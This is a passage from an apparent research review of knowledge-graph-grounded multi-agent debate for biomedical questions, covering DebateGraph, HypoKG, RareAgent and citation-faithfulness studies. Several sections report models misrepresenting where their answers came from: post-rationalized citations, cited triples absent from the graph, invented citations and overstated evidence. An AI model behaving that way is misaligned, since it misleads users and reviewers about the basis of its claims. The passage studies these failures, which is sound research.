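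RareAgent's knowledge graph supplies candidates more than evidence. It has few useful paths for the diseases RareAgent targets, which have no known drug treatments. According to a summary of its instructions, the Proponent should complete its supporting paths from "common sense and heuristics". It gives each link it adds a weight between 0 and 1 and a one-line reason. The result looks like a knowledge graph, but GPT-4o mini may have written much of it from parametric memory. The agents are told not to fabricate sources, and according to the paper, the evidence is only as reliable as the model.

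The main test covers 230 rare diseases and 74 drugs. It counts a drug-disease pair as correct if a registered clinical trial has tested the drug for that disease. A trial shows that researchers thought the drug worth trying, not that it works. One measure, AUROC, is the chance that a system ranks a random correct pair above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. RareAgent scored 0.662, compared with 0.544 for GPT-4o mini alone and 0.607 for the reasoning model o3-mini with a vote over several answers. RareAgent scored 0.497, no better than guessing, at finding drugs that patients with a disease should avoid.

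To see which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. They scored each version by AUPRC, a 0-to-1 measure that rewards placing correct pairs near the top of the ranking. The full system scored 0.438. Replacing the debate with a single agent lowered this to 0.407, and removing only the Skeptic lowered it to 0.431.

Feedback from the supervising agent, a feature unrelated to debate, had a much larger effect. After each investigation, this agent writes a critique and uses it to revise the other agents' instructions. Without this feedback, the score fell to 0.302, below the 0.361 that GPT-4o mini achieved alone. None of the tests removed the graph, so they don't measure how much the graph contributed.

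RareAgent also did better than GPT-4o mini on BioHopR, a set of biomedical questions that require one or two steps. Its precision was 33.9% on one-step questions and 17.7% on two-step questions, compared with 28.1% and 14.6% for GPT-4o mini. BioHopR is derived from PrimeKG, which is also one of RareAgent's data sources, so RareAgent's graph may have been unusually likely to contain the answers.

In one case, RareAgent recommended the heart drug flecainide for a rare inherited heart disease. In the only trial with reported results, patients had 72% fewer of a certain type of abnormal heartbeat on flecainide than on a placebo. RareAgent had no access to the trial record during its run, though GPT-4o mini's training data could have included information about the treatment. One successful recommendation also gives little indication of how many of the links in the supporting case were true.

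### Better documents in a biomedical competition

BioASQ is a competition in which systems use PubMed abstracts to answer biomedical questions. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that used an "agent quorum" of two to five models. Each agent starts with three random documents from the search results, keeps those it finds relevant and receives others in later rounds. The agents debate until they all strongly agree, their positions stop changing or they reach a limit on rounds.

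The results don't include a quorum without documents or a single agent matched to the quorum, so they can't isolate the effect of either retrieval or debate. But they do show how a debate can benefit from better retrieval. In one phase of the competition, teams had to find their own documents, while in another the organisers supplied expert-selected documents. Nine of the quorum's line-ups took part in both phases of the same round.

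With the experts' documents, the average F1 on list questions rose from 0.27 to 0.40, and eight of the nine line-ups improved. On questions that ask for a single name or term, five line-ups improved and four got worse. Yes/no answers did not improve overall. A list needs several facts, perhaps from several papers, so a poor search is more likely to leave something out, and a debate can't add an item that none of the agents has read about or remembers.

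In one round, Ribeiro and colleagues also had a judge model choose from independent answers without a debate. This scored 0.31 and 0.32 on list questions, compared with 0.18 to 0.25 for the quorums. The judge had candidates from different models, so the difference may not come from skipping the debate. Still, a debate is only worth running if it beats this simpler way of using several models.

Quorums of three models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters each matched or beat some line-ups of much larger models, although they did worse on list questions. The lack of gain below 32 billion parameters in MADKE may therefore be specific to the Qwen1.5 models.

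### Which combinations remain untested

The table includes two graph-based systems for general questions. In Debate on Graph, described earlier, agents simplify a question during the search. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* tests different ways for debaters to share a memory of facts.

| Study | Evidence | Task | Retrieval removed from the debate? | Debate removed? | What was scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
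| Wang and colleagues, main test | Text | General | Yes | Yes | Correct answers |
| Wang and colleagues, medical test | Text | Scientific | Yes | Yes | Correct answers |
| *MAD-Fact* | Text | General | Yes | Yes | Detection of false claims |
| Oh and colleagues | Text | Scientific | No | Yes | Quality of ideas |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Text | Scientific | No, but documents varied | No matched test | Correct answers |
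| Ma and colleagues, InsightAgents | Graph of papers | Scientific | Yes | Yes | Quality of ideas |
| *RareAgent* | Graph of facts, plus links the agents write | Scientific | No | Yes | Ranking of drugs |
| Debate on Graph | Graph of facts | General | No | In part | Correct answers |
| *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* | Graph of facts | General | No, but parts of the memory varied | No | Correct answers and resistance to planted falsehoods |

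No study in the table runs the same debate with and without a graph of facts, on scientific or general questions. InsightAgents can run without its graph, but that graph links papers and contains no triples about drugs or proteins. MADKE's medical exam is the only scientific test with all four conditions and an answer key, and it used models from 2023 and 2024 with textbook passages as evidence. None of the studies reports how many unsupported claims the debaters themselves made with and without evidence, although grounding is meant to reduce such claims.

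## Should debaters see triples or text, and should they see contradictions?

In the most direct test so far, debaters did better with original text than with triples, and much better when they could see that stored facts conflicted. The test uses DebateGraph, the system in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*. Three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b debate for two rounds, then a judge writes the answer. The agents share up to 1,500 tokens (roughly 1,100 words) of retrieved evidence. The researchers set a pass mark for each feature of the system before the runs, so they couldn't pick a favorable one afterwards.

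The evidence comes from LoCoMo, a non-scientific dataset of 10 long conversations between pairs of speakers. A language model converted the conversations into 9,769 triples. F1 here measures the word overlap between the debate's answer and the correct one.

### Why triples did worse than text

| Evidence given to the debaters | F1, dates and multi-step questions | Share of the right evidence | F1, single-fact questions | Share of the right evidence |
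|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.503 | 1.00 | 0.662 | 1.00 |
| Retrieved text | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.288 | 0.29 |
| Retrieved triples | 0.154 | 0.30 | 0.048 | 0.06 |

To pass, debates over triples had to beat debates over text by 0.03 without using more than twice the tokens. They lost by 0.150 on one set of questions and 0.240 on the other. Giving the debaters the whole conversation worked best, but it took about 148,000 tokens per question, 23 times as many as retrieved text.

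To test whether the triples lost only because the search found less of the right evidence, the researchers let the search consider 200 triples per question instead of 40. On the dates and multi-step questions, the share of the right evidence rose from 0.30 to 0.76, but F1 only rose from 0.154 to 0.155. They conclude that the form of the evidence was the problem, and that a block of triples is worse debate material than the same amount of dialogue, even when the triples contain the answer.

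That is a reasonable reading, but I would not treat it as settled.

The evidence budget stayed the same and, at the lower limit, already left out about 16 items per question, so it is hard to see how so much more of the right evidence fit. Irrelevant triples may also have distracted the debaters. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), one method retrieved 20 triples per question, which contained the full answer 99.7% of the time. Seven models still scored 10 to 23 percentage points lower with those triples than with a smaller, better-chosen set.

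Models also have difficulty with long paths. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) gave models the correct part of a graph for every question. The models scored 0.823 when the answer was one relation away and 0.208 when it was four relations away.

The result may not carry over to a curated scientific graph. A model extracted the DebateGraph triples from casual talk, and a single triple could express the answer to only about 20% of the questions. A question like "Which protein does this drug target?" suits a triple much better than one about why someone changed jobs.

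### Keeping the source passage with the triple

Extraction can also lose the detail that a question needs. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, tested this on the same LoCoMo conversations, with one model answering and no debate, and changed only what the system stored. The system answered 43.9% of questions correctly from pieces of the original text and 28.0% from short facts, decisions and events that a model had extracted. Storing both gave 42.5%, so adding the extracted facts to the text did no detectable harm.

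One study attributes the gap mainly to lost wording and dates. When the test used planted facts that each fit into one extracted statement, the system using extracted statements passed 81% of multi-step questions, compared with 25% to 56% for the text-based systems. Curated triples about drugs and proteins may be closer to that case. The model was also less likely to decline unanswerable questions when given text, which matters for hallucination. On 446 such questions from LoCoMo, it correctly declined 6.5% of the time with text and 15.0% with extracted facts.

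Graphs do better on questions that suit them. *Weaving Multi-Source Evidence for Biomedical Reasoning* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4-Turbo on questions built from two curated biomedical graphs, Monarch and SPOKE. Systems that used only the graphs scored 33.5 and 39.3 out of 100, while those that used only documents or web pages scored about 30. Systems that combined graphs and text scored 42.1 to 59.8. The systems differed in more than their evidence, and the graphs were bound to contain the answers because the questions were built from them. Even so, documents beat both graph-only systems on questions that asked for a disease matching several clues.

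Developers have combined triples and text in different ways. *SHREK* (2026) records which passage each triple came from and uses the graph only to find passages, so the answering model never reads a triple. The medical system in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) supplies both triples and five guideline passages, because the passages can contain conditions that the triples omit.

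Tests without debate therefore give some support for attaching passages to triples, but the approach has not been tested in a debate. DebateGraph's closest feature is a router that chooses text, triples or a mix for each question. On a set of questions that included planted errors, the router scored 0.321 and text alone scored 0.374. A version of the router that learned from its results ended up choosing text 93% of the time.

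### Showing a contradiction or picking a winner

Many shared memories resolve a contradiction before any agent sees it, often by keeping the newest fact. DebateGraph ranks conflicting facts by how current they are, then by a trust score, then by how many writers support them. Depending on a setting, the debaters see either only the top-ranked fact or the whole ranked set, along with who wrote each fact, its trust score, the amount of evidence for it and whether a later fact has replaced it.

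The researchers created contradictions by adding plausible false facts to the memory. The false facts were newer than the true ones, so a rule that favours recent facts would pick the false ones.

The first run had 100 questions, 51 of them with a planted error. Showing the whole set raised F1 by 0.084 on those 51 questions, which was enough to pass the accuracy threshold. The number of planted errors adopted in the debates fell from 5 to 3, but that could easily have been chance.

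The limit of 40 triples had hidden most of the effect. The search kept the triples nearest to the starting entity, then those with the highest trust, and ignored their relevance to the question. A speaker's name might connect to hundreds of facts, so the search often dropped the disputed one. It retrieved the contradiction for only 12 of the 51 questions. For the other 39, the debaters read the same evidence with either setting, so the setting couldn't make a difference.

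With a limit of 200, the search could reach 40 of the 51 contradictions. The researchers then ran all 122 questions for which they could plant an error. When the debaters saw the whole set instead of only the winner, F1 rose from 0.116 to 0.456 and adopted errors fell from 22 to 7, while token use barely changed. Among questions with a planted error, this gain in F1 was about four times that in the first run (0.340 versus 0.084). The paper reports an eightfold increase because it compares the gain with that of the whole first run, in which about half the questions had no planted error.

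Avoiding the planted errors accounts for at most 0.13 of that 0.340. Much of the rest probably came from showing the debaters the true fact again, since choosing the wrong side of a contradiction removes it. Showing the contradictions may also have hinted at where to look among dozens of triples, because each planted error contradicted the fact the question asked about. Running the same questions without planted errors would help separate these effects.

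In a separate test, removing recency from the ranking raised the top-ranked facts' score from 0 to 0.387, but the final answers' score stayed at about 0.32, so the debaters weren't simply following the ranking. But the experiment gave debaters the rival facts and their provenance together, so we can't tell how much the provenance helped.

A filter meant to keep errors out of the memory lowered F1 by 0.075 with the higher search limit. It scored each new fact partly on whether its entities were already in the graph. All the planted errors passed that part of the test, but only 53% of the correct answers did. In science, a filter like this could penalise a true finding about a newly described gene.

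The effect was weaker on HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia paragraphs. Its graphs are small enough that the search limit made no difference. Showing contradictions raised F1 by 0.111 on the 33 questions where the debaters saw one, but the gain over all 100 questions was 0.032 and could have been chance. Adopted errors fell only from 3 to 2 out of 67. Both tests used only gpt-oss-120b, so it is unclear how much the effect depends on the model.

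### When picking a winner is good enough

The benefit of showing both sides depends on how often the software would otherwise have picked the right one. For a rough estimate, we can use results from *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026), which tested six small open-weight models on 920 yes/no health questions, without debate. Average accuracy was 0.916 with only a correct document and 0.425 with only an incorrect one. With both documents, it was 0.825 when the correct one came first and 0.714 when it came second.

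Let *p* be the chance that the software ranks the correct document first. Expected accuracy is then:

```
winner only:   0.916·p + 0.425·(1 − p)
both, ranked:  0.825·p + 0.714·(1 − p)
```

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.76, and showing both is better below that. The threshold may be different for debaters, but the calculation helps explain why other results look less impressive than DebateGraph's, where the planted errors were designed to win.

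*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 282 questions with conflicting stored facts, where the newest fact was usually right. Keeping only the newest fact and keeping all of them both gave 97.5% accuracy. When the systems that kept every fact also declined to answer close calls, accuracy fell to 64.9%, while the share of wrong answers stayed at 2.1%. Keeping the conflict was more useful in a simulated task where an agent could check a fact before acting. The agent succeeded every time when it could see the conflict and 60% of the time when it couldn't.

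The newest scientific result isn't always the best evidence, since a small study from this year may be weaker than a large trial from five years ago. Reversing the document order changed 11% to 25% of the answers in the health test, so organisers could give different debaters the conflicting facts in different orders. Nobody appears to have tested this in a grounded debate.

### Disagreements between real studies

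DebateGraph's definition of a contradiction would miss many scientific ones. The system looks for facts with the same subject and relation but different objects, such as two birthplaces for one person. "Metformin activates AMPK" and "metformin inhibits AMPK" have the same subject and object but different relations, so the system would not group them.

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a rule better suited to science. The researchers searched a biomedical graph for pairs of entities with both positive and negative relations, then had an AI agent read the abstracts behind them. Of 88,617 cases, the agent classed only 10% as disagreements it couldn't reconcile from the abstracts. In another 51%, study conditions such as cell type explained the difference, and in most of the rest the findings were compatible. Two triples that seem to contradict each other may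 therefore both be true, and debaters often need the source passages to find out.

An entry in the evidence snapshot could keep the conflict and its sources together. This one uses a real disagreement from the dataset, about whether the heart hormone ANP stimulates or inhibits renin, an enzyme that helps raise blood pressure:

```
Conflict C1: ANP and renin
T1 (ANP, stimulates, renin)  rat kidney and kidney-slice studies; passages attached
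T2 (ANP, inhibits, renin)    other rat studies; passages attached
```

Seeing both sides doesn't guarantee a good decision. The researchers gave eight models 780 questions on which the studies disagreed but reviewers judged one conclusion clearly better supported. The models knew that the evidence conflicted and that they had to choose, yet they matched the reviewers' answer only 4% to 34% of the time. In 69% of the failures, the model didn't commit to a main conclusion. Most of the models did little or no reasoning before answering, and the reviewers' choice wasn't always the only defensible one. The models also didn't debate, so the results don't show whether an opponent would help a model weigh the studies or give it more reasons to hedge.

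### Conflicts lost between agents

Debaters can't discuss a contradiction if each has seen only half of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, studied this in legal document review. They planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in the documents for 11 tasks and asked three models to report any problems. A model worked alone, could delegate reading to other agents, or had to delegate all of it. When delegation was required, each worker had its own share of the documents and the lead agent couldn't open any.

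| Arrangement | Agents retrieved both figures | Both figures reached the lead | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Optional delegation | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Compulsory delegation | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Agents that were required to delegate found more of the evidence but detected fewer conflicts, because their workers often left one of the conflicting figures out of their reports. A revenue figure looks unremarkable to a worker who hasn't seen the figure that conflicts with it. The overall fall came from the two OpenAI models, while Claude Haiku 5.5 detected slightly more conflicts when it had to delegate than when it worked alone.

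Compulsory delegation helped when one worker read both figures, detecting 34.2% of the conflicts compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers read the two figures, it detected 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for a single agent. The researchers didn't assign the figures to one worker or two at random, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the conflicts were to find. A single agent also missed most of the conflicts, even though it had retrieved both figures half the time.

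Failed searches can disappear in the same way. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), single agents answered about 73% of questions correctly after a website refused them access, compared with 52% to 54% for delegated set-ups. In the delegated set-ups, the agent writing the answer saw only the other agent's final response, which might not mention that a source was missing.

Splitting the evidence among agents can still work if they have to defend what they read. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) gives each document its own debating agent, has another model combine their arguments, and reports better answers than earlier methods. An agent with one document has little else to discuss, so it is probably less likely to omit the disputed claim than a worker summarising a whole folder.

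In a grounded debate, it is safer to let at least one agent read both sides of a contradiction in full. The document-review results support this, but they come from delegation rather than debate. All of DebateGraph's debaters read the same evidence, so its experiments don't show what would happen if each side went to a different agent.

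## Why do agents still confabulate with the evidence in front of them?

An agent can have the right triples and the passages behind them and still make a claim they don't support. It may ignore the evidence and answer from memory, cite a true fact that is irrelevant to the claim, combine true facts into a mechanism that none of them contains, or present a weak link as a strong one. Checking identifiers misses most of these errors, as in the metformin debate. The experiments below tested models working alone, so they show what a debater is likely to get wrong but not whether an opponent would notice.

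### Answering from memory

Agents often fail to use a fact that the search has found. In *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave a model hospital records and relations from PrimeKG. The model has to connect the records to the relations. For example, a blood test might point to kidney failure that nobody entered as a diagnosis, while the graph lists one of the patient's drugs as unsafe in kidney failure.

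In a test with 1,199 questions for which such a connection existed, the search found the necessary path for 1,195, but the model answered 753 of them (63%) correctly. The earlier calculation of false claims assumed that agents use 90% of the facts they retrieve, which looks optimistic for questions like these. Some of the failures, though, may have come from misreading the patient's record rather than ignoring the graph.

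A model can also get the answer right without using the graph. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, six models received a graph about an unrelated question and permission to use their own knowledge. Their F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph, and 0.006 on the rest. The right answers came from memory, but an agent that attached one of the unrelated triples to such an answer would appear to have looked it up.

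When models were given the wrong graph, telling them to use only the supplied facts cut their F1 to 0.005. Their citations still weren't fully reliable. Even with the right graph, about 9% of the triples they cited matched nothing in it, although the matching program may have missed some genuine citations.

### Citing a true fact that doesn't support the claim

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife. An agent makes the same mistake when it cites metformin's use against diabetes in an argument about tumours, as in the earlier example.

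Retrieving through a graph can encourage this kind of citation. *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* (2026) tested a system that follows links between documents and found that its answers cited 11 to 15 items each, of which 12% to 23% were correct. On requirements for aircraft software, the share of faithful answers fell from 74% to 40% as the questions needed more steps. On Wikipedia paragraphs, that share rose from 42% to 58% because the extra paragraphs tended to support the answer.

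Scientific graphs are probably closer to the aircraft requirements, since "activates" and "inhibits" aren't interchangeable. The percentages are rough, though, because the judge model, GPT-5.4, changed its verdict on 41% of items when the researchers switched one component of the search.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A citation can support a claim and still give a false impression of where the claim came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced the model in producing it. This is stricter than ordinary faithfulness, which requires only that the claim follow from the evidence. A model may write an answer it learned in training and then pick a document that matches, which they call post-rationalization.

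Wallat and colleagues tested for this by having Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, answer questions using Wikipedia. They copied a few words of each answer into a document that the model had not cited for that statement, then asked again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, and 57% of the time when it was one the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited.

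Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the results with runs where they added no words. One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still there.

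The citation moved to the altered passage for 13% of claims across three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth based on web text. Three models that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, using rewards for correct answers, were no better, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web text. Those rewards don't depend on whether the model cites honestly, so there is little reason to expect an improvement.

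The 57% and the 13% aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original statement. In both studies, a model told to answer from the passages could also reasonably cite the altered passage, because it really does contain the words the researchers added. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. The test shows that matching words can move a citation, but not that the model chose the original citation after the fact.

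In a grounded debate, a matching triple shows that the graph supports a claim, but the agent might have made the same claim if the triple had been missing.

### Joining true facts into an unsupported mechanism

One example in *HypoKG*, the test of biomedical hypotheses introduced earlier, links the enzyme CDO1 to the disease primary hyperoxaluria type 1. CDO1 breaks down the amino acid cysteine. In the disease, the liver makes too much oxalate because another enzyme, AGXT, doesn't work. The path in the graph runs from CDO1 through a metabolic pathway to AGXT, and from there to the disease.

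One hypothesis proposes that a lack of CDO1 makes cysteine build up, that the surplus turns into a substance called glyoxylate, and that this worsens the excess of oxalate. What it assumes about the two enzymes is sound. But nothing in the path has surplus cysteine turning into glyoxylate, and the hypothesis states that step without any sign of doubt. (It comes from a condition in which the model saw only the names of the enzyme and the disease, but the path would not have filled the gap.)

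Another hypothesis about the same pair is that CDO1 "may modulate" the disease's severity, perhaps by affecting the supply of a molecule that AGXT needs. This also goes beyond the path, yet the researchers present it as a model answer and give it full marks because it is explicit about its uncertainty and includes a proposed experiment. Scientists have to guess beyond the recorded facts to form a hypothesis, but an agent confabulates when it presents the guess as something the evidence shows.

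### Stating a weak link as a strong one

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks clinical claims against quotations, classifies a claim as an unsupported addition if the quotation doesn't make the point at all, and as an overstatement if the quotation makes it more weakly. Overstatements include changing "may consider" to "should" and presenting an association as a cause.

The same rule applies to triples. Suppose a snapshot contains (gene X, is associated with, disease Y). An agent that writes "gene X causes disease Y" has overstated the triple, and an opponent can point to the name of the relation. If the agent writes "gene X acts through inflammation", it has added a claim that isn't in the triple, and the opponent should ask for another triple that supports it.

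Asking the agent how strong its evidence is may not help much. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examined 22 open-weight models using clinical claims, 20,611 of which were graded for strength of evidence. A simple statistical method could recover the grades from the models' internal activity, but the models' answers when asked for a grade did not reflect those grades. Storing a grade with each triple, where a source provides one, seems safer.

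*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), a preliminary study, found that models sometimes recognised true causal links well but consistently struggled to reject unsupported ones, and often invented citations. A debater assigned to find weak claims may have the same difficulty rejecting unsupported ones.

### HypoKG's 13,200 hypotheses

*HypoKG* tests how much of a convincing hypothesis comes from the graph. It uses 550 paths, each leading from an enzyme-related entity to a rare disease in 4 to 11 steps. A PubMed search found no prior literature linking 94.5% of the entity-disease pairs. Six models each wrote one hypothesis per path under each of four conditions, for a total of 13,200 hypotheses.

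Language models then scored each hypothesis out of 5 separately for relevance, mechanism, testability, novelty and evidence proportionality (whether the strength of a claim matches the evidence for it).

| What the model saw | Total out of 25 | Evidence proportionality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 12.43 | 1.55 |
| Full path, with instructions to find the key step | 15.14 | 2.81 |
| Full path, with instructions to weigh the steps first | 14.96 | 2.78 |
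| Enzyme and disease only | 16.68 | 2.58 |

Models that saw only the two endpoints scored highest overall, mainly because their hypotheses were more novel, relevant and testable. They were free to invent any link between the two names. Models with the full path had to work with what it contained, and experts found only about 40% of the paths to be directly supported at every step. (The low total for "enzyme only" is partly an artefact. The prompt didn't name a disease, and the judges then marked the hypotheses down for choosing the wrong one.)

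Models scored about 0.2 points higher on evidence proportionality with the full path than with the endpoints alone. However, the judges knew what evidence each model had, and the scoring rule depended on it. A model with the path earned points for using it well. A model without the path could score at most 3 if it stated an unsupported mechanism without admitting uncertainty. The same hypothesis could therefore earn different scores in different conditions, although it makes sense not to penalise a model for omitting steps it never saw. The full-path prompts also warned that some steps might be weak, which probably encouraged caution.

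The models differed a great deal. The table below gives their scores for evidence proportionality, and the last column shows how far each model's score fell when the researchers shuffled the path under the "key step" instructions.

| Model | Path, key step | Path, weigh steps | Endpoints only | Fall after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.41 | 3.04 | 2.98 | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 0.94 |
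| MedGemma-27B | 3.02 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.60 | 2.27 | 2.81 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 2.75 | 2.99 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| BioMistral-7B | 1.95 | 2.15 | 2.09 | 0.20 |

The path made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered Llama's score. GPT-4o gained the most, but its main judge was Qwen3-235B, while GPT-4o was the main judge for the other five models. Without GPT-4o, the average advantage of the full path falls from 0.23 to 0.12 with the "key step" instructions and from 0.20 to 0.04 with the other instructions.

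The expert check is better evidence that the path helped. Three specialists scored the hypotheses for 55 paths without being told which condition each came from. Their average scores for evidence proportionality were 3.48 and 3.18 with the full path and 2.11 with only the endpoints, a much larger gap than the judge models found. For 50 of the 55 paths, all three considered the endpoint-only hypothesis a speculative leap. The specialists could probably guess some of the conditions, since a hypothesis that discusses the intermediate steps must have come from a model that saw them.

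### Did the models use the path?

To find out, the researchers took the 518 paths that were long enough to shuffle, kept the enzyme and the disease in place, and shuffled the steps between them. The average evidence proportionality score fell by 0.793 with the "key step" instructions and by 0.592 with the other instructions, while novelty hardly changed. (These averages leave out GPT-4o. Including it would make the first drop about 0.78.) The instructions and the entities were the same as before, so the order of the steps must have affected the scores.

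*HypoKG* treats this as proof that the models used the path, and most of them probably did. But if the judges also read the shuffled version, they would have found less support in it even for an unchanged hypothesis. BioMistral's score fell by only 0.023 with the "weigh steps" instructions, which is some evidence against that explanation, but its scores were already low and had less room to fall.

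Longer paths were harder for models to use. Compared with the enzyme alone, paths that crossed between types of biological data four times added 4.72 points to the total, while those that crossed eight times added only 0.33. Given a long path, models tended to develop its strongest local step and leave out the enzyme or the disease.

### Why a correct answer is weak evidence of grounding

A correct answer is good evidence that an agent used the graph only if the agent would probably have been wrong without it. Drug names show how hard this is to judge. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* tested a model on what several new drugs treat. Without a graph, the model linked tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome about 83% of the time, apparently by inference, but it correctly answered what pivekimab sunirine treats, a rare blood cancer, only once in 12 attempts.

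Suppose an agent is equally likely to have used the graph or its memory, and the graph always gives the right answer. If *m* is the chance of getting the answer right from memory, then:

```
chance that a correct answer came from the graph = 1 / (1 + m)
```

The result is about 92% for pivekimab sunirine, but it is 55% for tividenofusp alfa, so we learn almost nothing from the correct answer. Using invented facts avoids this problem. When the researchers built a graph with random names, access to it raised accuracy by about 77 percentage points, compared with a change of at most 5.5 points on public facts.

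A system can even score well while ignoring half of its evidence. Du, Khan and colleagues trained an existing system, GraphCare, to pick which of five drugs had the relevant connection to a patient. It chose correctly 60.9% of the time with the patient's data and 64.5% without it, because it had learned which drugs tended to be the answer. On the questions where that shortcut failed, its accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 58.2% for their own system.

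Scores based on wording can also fail to detect a loss of evidence. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites work by Ahmad and Khan in which removing the graph eliminated all traceable evidence, but the answers' wording stayed as close to the reference answers as before.

### Altering the evidence

A stronger test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes too. These are four ways to do this with the small graph from earlier, in which metformin activates AMPK (T1), AMPK activates TSC2 (T2), and TSC2 inhibits mTORC1 (T3).

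| Test | Change to the evidence | What an agent relying on the graph should do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a fact | Delete T2 | Report a gap between AMPK and TSC2 |
| Reverse a fact | Change T3 to "TSC2 activates mTORC1" | Conclude that metformin activates mTORC1 |
| Shuffle the path | Keep the entities but rearrange the links between them | Stop proposing the original mechanism |
| Withhold the endpoints | Replace "metformin" and "mTORC1" with codes | Draw the same conclusion about the coded names |

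*HypoKG* found that two names can be enough for an agent to tell a persuasive story, which is why it is useful to withhold the endpoints' names. An agent can't remember anything about "drug A" and "complex B", so it has to work from the triples.

Du, Khan and colleagues show most clearly what happens when a fact is removed. Their system picked the right drug out of five for 57.5% of 1,244 patients. When they deleted the single relation that held the answer, accuracy fell to 29.9%, almost the same as the 29.3% the system reached with no graph. Giving the right drug another drug's relations lowered accuracy to 23.7%, and shuffling the relations among all five drugs lowered it to 18.5%, slightly below chance. The benefit therefore came from one specific fact, not from more text about drugs.

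The result was less clear-cut on 70 questions from a study of Alzheimer's disease. Deleting the decisive relation lowered the model's AUROC from 0.860 to 0.714, still well above the 0.558 it scored without the graph, so the model may have been using clues in the remaining relations.

Reversing the evidence can also reverse a model's verdict. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a model wrote a graph of the possible causal links among variables, then used it to judge a causal statement. The researchers replaced the graph with a valid one that made the opposite verdict correct. The model changed its verdict in 173 of 192 cases (90.1%), but in only 28.1% when it could also see the original description of the problem.

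This matters for debates in which each triple comes with its source passage. If researchers reverse the triple but leave the passage alone, an agent may follow the passage, so they should change both. Whether the triple or the passage has more influence seems to depend on the model. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that false graph facts generally did more damage than false text, but that false text did more damage in reasoning models.

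Which fact they reverse also matters. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) altered single links in the chains that connect drugs to diseases. Models did much worse when the altered link was in the middle of the chain than when it was the link from the drug itself. An agent might therefore pass the test when T1 changes and fail it when T2 or T3 does.

If an agent keeps its original conclusion after a reversal and cites the altered triple in support, that is strong evidence of confabulation, because the triple now contradicts the conclusion. Keeping the conclusion is weaker evidence on its own, since the agent may know that TSC2 inhibits mTORC1 and be right to reject the altered triple.

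In a debate, researchers would have to make the change in every agent's copy of the snapshot, or one agent could supply a fact missing from another's copy. They should also compare the opening statements, which the agents write before they can influence one another.

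## What happens when the graph lacks a fact or has it wrong?

An agent that searches a knowledge graph for a claim and finds nothing has learned very little, because the database can return the same empty list for several reasons. The claim may be false, true but missing from the graph, or unstudied, or the agent may have searched in the wrong place.

### Silence and denial

A graph can contradict a claim or lack information about it. It contradicts a claim if it contains a triple that can't be true when the claim is true. The small metformin graph contradicts the claim that TSC2 activates mTORC1, because it records that TSC2 inhibits mTORC1. But it has no triple about vitamins, so it lacks information about whether metformin lowers vitamin B12. Long-term use of the drug can lower B12, so an agent that took the empty result as a "no" would be wrong.

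Whether an empty result means "no" depends on the database. If an airline's timetable lists no flight at 3 a.m., there is no flight, because the airline enters every flight it runs. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption. Biomedical graphs need the open-world assumption, under which a missing entry means the answer is unknown, because they mostly record relations that somebody has found, and a study that finds no effect often adds nothing to them. An agent told to rely only on the graph can easily treat a missing entry as a "no", especially if it has to answer yes or no.

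Benchmarks do little to discourage models from answering when information is missing. In *BioKGBench*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024) had models label 1,385 biomedical claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Only 1.7% of the claims, about 24, belonged in the last group, so a model that never used that label would have lost few points.

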